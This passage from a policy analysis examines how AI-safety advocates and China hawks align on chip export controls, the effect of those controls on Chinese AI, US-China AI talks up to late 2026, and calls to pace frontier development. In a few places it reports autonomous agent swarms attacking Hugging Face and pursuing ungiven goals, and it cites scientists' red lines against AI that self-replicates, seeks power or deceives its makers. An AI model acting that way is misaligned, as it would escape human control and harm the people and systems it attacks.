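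According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that his company needed billions from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that rules on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Both warnings came before CSET opened in 2019. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that since the mid-2010s the arms-race idea has been used mainly by people with industry interests, mostly to resist regulation.

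Technology firms have also invoked competition with China against safety advocates. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the federal AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its arguments for more data centres and looser copyright rules. In their study of the phrase "AI cold war", He and Heeks report the complaint that such language serves technology firms and defence contractors. Technology firms would presumably have made these arguments even if no safety advocate had mentioned China.

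Safety advocates helped spread the idea that an AI race could have a permanent winner. Many people worried about AI safety believed that human-level AI might come soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first could gain a permanent advantage. This is more specific than a general sense that China is catching up, which is all that a company seeking a defence contract needs. Transformer reports that these ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and names CSET and RAND among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Spreading these ideas is the most plausible way the alliance could have fed a race, because an official who thinks second place is permanent will find it very hard to agree to a pause.

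Aschenbrenner is the clearest example. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of chips and power plants to beat China, though he hoped the United States could slow down later. He then started an investment fund that puts most of its money into energy, chips and data centres, and is now reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion.

Most safety organisations have been much more restrained. In August 2023 an AI safety researcher complained to the Center for AI Safety that its newsletter had described "the US and China" as competing for chips. He pointed out that most of the competition was between companies, and that Google probably cared more about Microsoft's supply than about Alibaba's. The newsletter had also said that "China" was trying to preserve its access to chips, which treated smugglers and investors as one actor and left out Nvidia's own efforts to keep selling there. A reader replied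 that governments do influence the industry through subsidies and export rules.

The researcher was right about the wording, but such sentences probably had little effect on policy. Seventeen months later Alexandr Wang, the head of the defence contractor Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

Anthropic is harder to classify. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, it refers to the "tools for AI dominance" that companies in democracies have built and asks America not to squander its advantage. It also credits export controls with defending the lead in computing power. This language doesn't show whether the company is thinking mainly about safety, democracy or its market.

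### Whether anyone sped up because of the alliance

Showing that the alliance caused a government to speed up would require a document like Jeff Alstott's email on licensing AI, or an official's own account of being persuaded. Transformer's history connects people from the safety camp much more strongly with the export controls than with decisions to spend more or regulate less.

If the alliance raised military spending on AI, it most likely did so through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, of which Matheny was a member. In 2021 the commission recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request then rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But many of the commission's members came from industry, including its chairman, Eric Schmidt. Scale AI and the software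 company Palantir were also pressing for more military spending on AI, and both won large contracts. Matheny's membership therefore doesn't show that the safety camp's arguments affected the budget.

There is also good evidence that Biden's officials thought in terms of a race. Axios reported in January 2025 that, in private, his senior aides explained every move as a way to keep China from winning. This shows what they believed but not where they got the idea, since the hawks had been telling them much the same thing.

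Trump's first big decision on AI doesn't fit the criticism well. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day he took office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that the revocation was right, but it could hardly have been the reason for it. Several of Trump's advisers also rejected the safety camp's idea that the race has a finish line. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent human-level AI a harmful distraction. The administration got its enthusiasm for speed mainly from technology investors who disliked the safety movement.

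The chip bills link the alliance to an AI race more directly. If the final defence bill keeps the Senate's requirement for a plan to win the AI race, Americans for Responsible Innovation will have helped to pass a law that treats winning as official policy. But the plan would not necessarily lead to more spending or weaker rules.

It isn't clear that the Chinese government is racing towards superintelligence. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy, AI+, never mentions human-level AI and concentrates on using existing AI throughout the economy. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, which a serious national effort would probably require. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the outcome depended only on computing power and a race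 to human-level AI. He sees Chinese developers competing more on efficiency and practical uses. Several Chinese chief executives do say they want to build human-level AI, but they have much less money for it than their American rivals.

Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 also suggests that China is not desperate to reach superintelligence first, because a government that was would have let its companies buy every chip they could get.

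Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore argues, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that the narrative of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper warns that China may feel compelled to join the race if this narrative takes hold. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation provoke more of each other, and suggests that a cornered China might look for leverage over Taiwan. These fears are reasonable, but they are mostly about what China might do. So far, China has responded most clearly to the controls themselves, in chips and in how its companies release models.

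### What the controls did to Chinese chips and models

Others share Jensen Huang's view that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that the restrictions appear to have encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology with their own.

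The reply is that China already wanted technological self-reliance. Jin and colleagues themselves trace that goal to two successive five-year plans, the first of which began in 2016, long before the chip controls of October 2022. The controls may have made the policy more urgent and given Huawei more customers, but Beijing would probably have pursued it without them. The controls on chipmaking machines have also limited China's ability to make chips, helping to keep Huawei's output far below that of American companies.

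Chinese developers have also complained about the controls. IT Brief reports that, in a debate at Johns Hopkins University, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying, "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He said money had never been the problem. This is good evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek, but it doesn't refute the critics, because a shortage can slow a company now and still encourage it, or its government, to pay for alternatives that work later.

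There is the same disagreement about whether the controls led to DeepSeek's efficient models. Amodei denies that they were the main cause of its innovations, pointing out that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, perhaps a third to a half as many as a leading American company. Jin and colleagues see DeepSeek as an example of how Chinese companies innovate under pressure. They found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted their attention towards methods that need less computing power, relative to researchers in other countries.

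The paper's most original finding is about open models, whose weights anyone can download. It is based on how often developers copied language-model projects on the website GitHub to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copying rose by 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China, but by only 0.012 for American ones. The difference is small, about one extra copy of each project every seven or eight weeks, and some of it may come from other events around the same time. But the gap was widest around the export controls that directly restricted access to computing power, which makes a connection to the policies more likely.

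These changes could be bad for safety even if the controls preserve the American lead. If Chinese companies rely on open models, more people in every country can run powerful AI and remove its safeguards. If researchers learn to train good models with fewer chips, governments will find it harder to control AI by controlling chips. But Chinese companies had reasons besides the controls to publish their models. Both governments were already encouraging open-source AI before the controls, and a company that publishes a good model can win users abroad.

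How much this matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. If Amodei was right to expect it in 2026 or 2027, Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's chips will probably come too late to make much difference. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) disputes the belief that the United States can "lock in" an advantage, and looks ahead to 2035. By then China may have a chip industry that the United States can't restrict, and Washington would have lost one of its few ways to slow Chinese AI.

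## Whether the security framing damaged talks between the US and China

American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in 2023 and 2024, and resumed the talks in May 2026 after a break of about 18 months. On the whole, the meetings did not end soon after the main chip controls took effect, which suggests that the controls and speeches about beating China did not make them impossible. It is much harder to say whether the talks would have achieved more without the controls.

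Some critics say the controls themselves turned Beijing against cooperation, while Zilan Qian blames the habit of calling them AI safety measures. Diplomatic records are better evidence about the effect of the controls than about the effect of the language, because officials rarely say which words discouraged them.

| US measure | Date | Time until the next official contact on AI | China's response |
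|---|---|---|---|
| First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools | October 2022 | About 13 months | A complaint at the World Trade Organization |
| Tighter chip limits | October 2023 | Two weeks | Export permits for graphite |
| Controls on memory for AI chips, and 140 more companies on the Entity List | December 2024 | 17 months | A ban on selling the US gallium, germanium and antimony |
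| Licences for the H20 | April 2025 | 13 months | Talks on the chip as part of a tariff dispute |
| Entity List extended to subsidiaries | September 2025 | Seven and a half months | Licences for rare-earth minerals |
| Curbs on renting chips abroad | November 2026 | Three days | A threat of countermeasures |

The waits were not consistently longer after more severe controls. The longest ones fall around the change of president in January 2025, so their length fits the political calendar more closely.

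### The meetings under Biden

Two weeks after the Biden administration tightened the controls on China's AI industry in October 2023, China still sent its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, to Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park. China and the United States were among the 28 countries that, with the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration wasn't binding, and China didn't join the plan for testing models that a smaller group of governments and companies announced the next day.

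Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second meeting. Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods the same day, which is unlikely to have helped. The meeting is the critics' strongest evidence, because the restrictions took up part of the only formal meeting on AI risk that the two governments held in Biden's term.

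The United States and China cooperated more easily in other settings. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American UN resolution on safe AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. When the United States restricted memory chips two weeks later, China responded with its ban on mineral exports but did not withdraw from the nuclear commitment.

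### The gap in 2025

Trump took office in January 2025 with little interest in AI risk, the subject of the Geneva meeting. At an international AI summit in Paris that February, China signed the final declaration and the United States refused to. The two governments spent much of the year fighting over tariffs, which at one point exceeded 100% on each side. They kept meeting about trade, so Beijing had not cut off contact, but AI risk wasn't on the agenda.

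In autumn 2025 an export control nearly wrecked a summit between Trump and Xi. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on the list. On 9 October China announced sweeping licence requirements for rare-earth minerals, and Trump replied that there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi. They still met three weeks later and suspended both measures for a year. This is good evidence that export controls can endanger diplomacy, but the Commerce Department's rule covered thousands of companies in many industries and had little to do with concerns about AI safety.

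China was also building its own forums. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would give developing countries a larger voice than Western summits had given them. A year later China had AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A government that wants to lead such a group has less need for private talks with Washington, regardless of US chip policy.

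### The dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described a broader purpose, saying the two countries should promote the development and governance of AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two governments also described the rest of the summit differently. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the official accounts and concluded that the US emphasized deals and China a doctrine. Fudan University (2026) was optimistic about cooperation on AI in the long term.

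In mid-July, soon after the agreement, reports appeared that the Senate would put three chip bills into its defence bill. The Chinese embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, told Washington to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Days later, Reuters reported that the two governments were still planning AI talks for September, the first under Trump, despite the bills (cited in Washington Examiner, 2026, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

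The talks took place in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations, just before Xi's visit to Washington. When the visit ended, both governments announced that the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI, and that they would hold another exchange in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The two governments disagreed on what to call AI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and continued to write "artificial intelligence".

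The inclusion of the AI talks in trade negotiations matters more than their name. China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as part of the economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round dealt with tariffs and the extension of a trade truce. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had instead suggested that separate meetings on chip exports would improve the atmosphere for talks on AI. Under the present arrangement, a dispute about soybeans or chips could easily hold up a discussion of AI systems escaping human control.

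The leaders' positions also differed, and at the White House Trump seemed less interested in restraint than Xi did. Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

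### The test in November 2026

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that renting these data centres supplies about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. The rule was a serious blow to China, at least on paper, and an embarrassing one for Xi as host of the summit.

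Beijing protested the next day. Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

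The meeting went ahead on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the Chinese account didn't mention AI chips. But it quoted Xi as saying that the countries should manage differences they couldn't yet resolve, which NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* takes as a veiled reference to the curbs. Xi also said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

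Bessent announced a more definite result. He told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would go well beyond the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons. But neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nobody has defined a major operation or said what a human must do in one, so a person who approves a machine's plan in two seconds would technically count as involved.

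Other talks continued. Officials held their first meeting on farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). On 24 November China extended its suspension of the export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). The extension is stronger evidence of continued cooperation than any friendly gesture, because withholding those minerals was Beijing's obvious way to retaliate.

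China may only be waiting. The suspension lasts two months, the trade truce expires on 10 January, and the two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December. The rule's effect also depends on how strictly Commerce enforces it. Commerce reviews licence applications case by case with no stated criteria, so Beijing has a reason to see how it handles them before giving up its own concessions.

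### What Chinese officials object to

Chinese officials have consistently complained that the United States restricts Chinese technology without good reason. They said so in Geneva in 2024, in the embassy's statement on the chip bills, and in the protests of November 2026. In November both ministries specifically attacked the use of national security as a justification, so in that sense they do object to security framing.

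They don't appear to object to AI safety, which Xi raised in Washington and again in Shenzhen. None of the three statements on the 2026 bills and curbs accuses the United States of using safety as a pretext. If Qian is right about the language, the harm is more likely to show among the scientists who would have to do the joint work.

### Scientists and China's safety network

Unofficial meetings continued through several rounds of controls. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and in 2024 they published a shared glossary so that each side would know what the other meant by its terms.

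The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in Britain in October 2023. At its Beijing meeting in March 2024, Western scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined Chinese colleagues such as Andrew Yao in proposing red lines for AI. They said no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyber-attacks on its own, or deceive its makers. The scientists met again in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025, during the gap in official talks. Such statements don't bind any government, but some of the Chinese participants advise their own.

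In February 2025 China announced its own counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of its main purposes is to represent China in exchanges with foreign institutes. The network appeared after the controls had been in place for more than two years, which is some evidence that they did not drive Chinese experts away from safety work.

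Security framing probably did more damage on the American side of this channel. CnAISDA's natural partner was the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI four months later and soon published its unflattering evaluation of DeepSeek. Chinese scientists could still work with CAISI on methods for detecting deceptive models, but they would have to explain at home why they were helping an agency whose job includes showing that Chinese AI is inferior.

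Counts of joint papers are a limited guide to whether the security framing damaged cooperation. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that US-China AI collaborations had roughly quadrupled since 2010, but grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest rate in that period. The slowdown began before the first big chip controls, when the pandemic had stopped travel and American prosecutors were pursuing academics with Chinese ties, so a later fall might have happened even without the controls. The counts also include all AI research, and a drop in joint work on image recognition would be little evidence of a drop in cooperation on safety.

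### Other reasons talks stop and start

Beijing has cut off talks before to punish Washington over Taiwan. In August 2022, two months before the first broad chip controls, it cancelled military talks and suspended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited the island. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. China made no similar announcement about AI talks after any chip control. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi warned of serious damage to relations if Washington mishandled Taiwan, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*.

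Some analysts think the export controls encouraged Beijing to talk. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judges that China, facing economic trouble at home, wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV in November that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option. If they are right, controls give China a reason to negotiate, though perhaps about the controls rather than AI risk.

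According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said the Trump administration had asked for the AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and that more curbs would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Supporters of each government thus believe the other side came to the talks because it was losing. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that Xi minds the curbs less than his ministries' statements suggest. He was already holding back imports of Nvidia's H200 to help domestic chipmakers, and a rule that stops Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia also pushes them toward domestic chips.

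AI had also become more frightening. By May 2026 both governments knew about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and by September they had seen autonomous agents attack Hugging Face. This could explain why Trump, who had ignored the subject in 2025, agreed to an incident channel a year later, even if chips played no part in his decision.

Nobody can know what talks would have taken place without the controls. The Geneva meeting might have led to a second one, or Biden's tariffs and the American election might have ended the process anyway. The record is also small, with six major controls and about as many meetings, and several possible causes changed at once in 2025. It therefore doesn't support the claim that the controls did no harm or that they led China to negotiate.

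American officials sometimes hold back controls for diplomatic reasons. HeadTopics cites reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits before Shenzhen, and quotes him as saying that you don't "want to insult China just before you get there". If Washington tends to delay the controls most likely to ruin a summit, summits will seem to survive controls more easily than they really would.

The controls did not prevent official talks on AI. US and Chinese officials were in contact about AI within two weeks of the 2023 controls and within three days of the 2026 ones. The controls may still have made the talks shallower, by using up time and giving Chinese officials a standing grievance. Chris McGuire, the former official who had criticised the H200 licences, suspects that September's modest results were close to the most that relations allowed. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident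 channel*, he attributes this to China being close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, rather than to the controls.

### Whether the controls are for sale

Beijing has reason to treat American controls as negotiable. In 2025 Bessent described the H20 restriction as a negotiating chip. The rule on subsidiaries lasted about six weeks before Trump suspended it in exchange for rare earths. In November 2026 Trump suggested he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed.

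China wants the controls lifted, so the United States could ask in return for measures that make AI safer, such as inspections or a limit on training runs. So far, it has instead traded the controls for a calmer trade relationship and minerals such as rare earths. Safety advocates who supported the controls to slow the spread of dangerous AI gain nothing from these trades.

The hawks' chip bills would stop a president from making some of these deals alone. That would protect the controls from being traded away for little in return, but it would also prevent a president from offering to relax them in any serious negotiation over AI risk unless Congress changed the law. Safety advocates who support the bills and hope for a treaty have given this surprisingly little attention.

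### Talks that give away no technology

Researchers have tried to identify subjects that the two governments could discuss without helping each other build better AI. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages and found considerable overlap on making algorithms transparent and systems reliable. Shared vocabulary makes talks easier to start, but it may hide disagreement. For example, an American regulator may want transparency so that customers can contest a decision, while a Chinese regulator may want it so that the state can supervise what people read.

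*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues, assesses subjects for joint research by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opening to do harm. Tests for biological weapons are poorly suited to cooperation by this standard, because a good test reveals what its designers know about such weapons. The paper favours work on shared protocols and on verification, meaning ways to check that someone is keeping an agreement. Both sides would have to trust these tools, which is a good reason to develop them together.

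The incident channel fits the same idea. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use it. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how bad an incident must be before they tell each other. They would also need technical staff to run it. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Around 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

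Hawks who oppose any talks argue that Beijing uses them to gain time. They say that Washington delays its controls to keep the talks friendly while China keeps buying or copying what it needs, and that American officials come home with a promise nobody can enforce. They can cite Xi's 2015 promise to Barack Obama that China would not steal commercial secrets by hacking, which US officials later accused China of breaking. Trump's delays before Shenzhen suggest that this worry is reasonable. Not all conservatives reject talks. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicts that further contact will manage tensions and test China's commitments without resolving the main conflicts.

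In July 2026, former US officials made a hawkish argument for safety talks with China, saying that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States. This is a good reason to limit the talks to accidents, testing methods and emergency contacts, where neither side loses much if the other learns about its work.

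A channel is also useful only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

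## The 2026 call to slow AI development and where the two agendas part

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked Washington to help build the means to slow AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for an actual slowdown. Unlike chip controls, a slowdown would require China hawks to restrain American laboratories, and most of those who answered Amodei refused.

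### What the employees and Amodei asked for

The employees published their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones (6abc, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). The tools were for use only if a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), so headlines about a call for a slowdown overstated the request. The software developer Willison (2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to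 slow it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He didn't want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

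1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need the government's help with some of this, because the law restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and find ways to check compliance.

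China also affects the second step. Amodei wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they had room to slow down (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). He therefore asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The hawks' joint letter of June 2026 listed similar measures, so a hawk could accept the part of the essay about China and reject the rest.

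### How the hawks answered

Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. On 14 September he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, according to L.A. Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also refused, because "China will overlap us". In The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, he warns that emergency rules would lose the race. Johnson's refusal is more informative about the alliance than Trump's because two months later he spoke of a growing consensus for chip restrictions. His positions are consistent, since restricting Nvidia's sales holds China back and does little harm to American laboratories, while a slowdown would use up some of their lead.

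Other opponents attacked Amodei's motives. The Defense Department posted a graphic promising "Americanism, not effective altruism". According to the pro-Trump newsletter Dossier, Vice President JD Vance suggested that the companies' request for regulation might be a "Trojan horse" to protect them from competitors. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative publication that is hawkish on China, called Amodei the most annoying chief executive in the country.

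David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the most substantial reply. He said he would support any company that chose to slow down, but that companies didn't need an exemption from antitrust law to "form a cartel" or an approval process in place of product liability. His suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could protect the companies already ahead. But his answer doesn't solve the problem that led Amodei to want an agreement, which is that a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one.

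The second possible answer was to accept a slowdown once China had been held back. Amodei stated this position more clearly than any hawk did. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer came fairly close, though he didn't ask for a slowdown. He sponsored the MATCH Act, demanded a classified briefing on frontier model testing and Chinese access to chips, and said Congress had to act if Trump didn't. He accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called slowing the flow of chips to China "the only real lever" in UA.News' *Congressman Himes calls chip restrictions a US lever against China*. He doubted the United States could stay ahead forever and wanted to preserve its lead for as long as possible, but he didn't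 say how to use that time.

A third group, which overlapped with the first, was willing to negotiate with Beijing. The administration refused to slow down but opened an AI dialogue with China the same month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke for the administration on the dialogue, said that laboratories should be accountable for what they build but that the country had to stay ahead of China, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. The Heritage Foundation, one of whose analysts signed the June letter, expected further contact to manage tensions. These hawks would talk about accidents and emergency contacts, which falls far short of an agreement to limit what either country builds.

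It is less clear where the leading sponsors of the chip bills stand. John Moolenaar gave a television interview in November, and the Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026) lists its subjects as Nvidia, Trump's trip to Asia and the need to pass the export bills. After Jensen Huang's closed-door interview on 1 December, Brian Mast complained of "willful blindness" to national security (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*). Neither statement addresses whether American laboratories should slow down.

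The think tank analysts signed the June letter before either pacing text appeared. Their warning about losing the American lead is also an argument against any slowdown that China doesn't share. Brendan Steinhauser, one of the two signatories from safety groups, had asked Trump a month before the letter to require government approval of dangerous models, so the signatories probably disagree about what should follow the chip controls.

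### Whether an American lead leaves time to slow down

Amodei had explained how a lead could make AI safer in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. If the United States was two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be 18 months ahead, even if China didn't slow down. If the two countries were level, any American delay would put China in front. He also said that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and that export controls are a way to hold a rival back.

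A smaller lead leaves less time to slow down. Shortly before that interview, Amodei had estimated that DeepSeek was seven to ten months behind American companies. In September 2026 he hoped that slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two". A ten-month lead is shorter than a one-year delay, so either China would have to slow down too or the lead would have to grow first.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei hoped to widen the lead on China over three to five years, which could make limits easier to negotiate. But the swarm he feared might arrive within one year, so his plan for China could take several times longer than he thought the world had. He said the three steps need not happen strictly in order, and he suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. But nobody has said how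 large a lead would be enough, so a hawk who promises to consider a slowdown once China is far enough behind can put it off for years.

Chris Hyams, a former technology executive, thinks a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than Johnson fears. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) writes that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing power and improve their models partly by distilling American ones. If American companies slowed down, he argues, the Chinese would probably slow down too. He sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI rules, and he doesn't show how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. If he is right, the hawks' main objection would be much weaker. Amodei's proposed crackdown on distillation would then take away a source of Chinese companies' progress, but it would also make their speed depend less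 on what American companies did.

Others doubt that the lead matters in the way Amodei assumes. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which abilities count towards a lead, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why the United States should expect to control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these. Amodei needs to answer this last question, because he warns in his own essay that people may lose control of AI.

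The Chinese government objected to the conditions on China. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the warnings "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times described the essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A telecoms analyst told the Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". A state newspaper would probably say this in any case, but Amodei did ask Beijing to negotiate after it had fallen further behind, and a government that thinks it is catching up has good reason to refuse. Around the same time, though, the head of China's Ministry of State Security argued that AI threatened Communist Party rule and called for tighter control.

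### Where the camps agree, bargain and oppose each other

The table compares particular people and organisations, because neither camp has a single position on most of these issues.

| Issue | Relation | A position from the safety side | A position from the hawks' side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Agree | Amodei wants no sales of powerful chips to China | Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts sponsor bills to restrict chips and chipmaking tools |
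| Laboratory security | Agree | Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft | Moolenaar's bill would have the National Security Agency write a guide to it |
| Domestic safety rules | Bargain | Amodei wants compulsory testing and audits | Nathaniel Moran sponsors a shutdown bill; Johnson warns against emergency rules |
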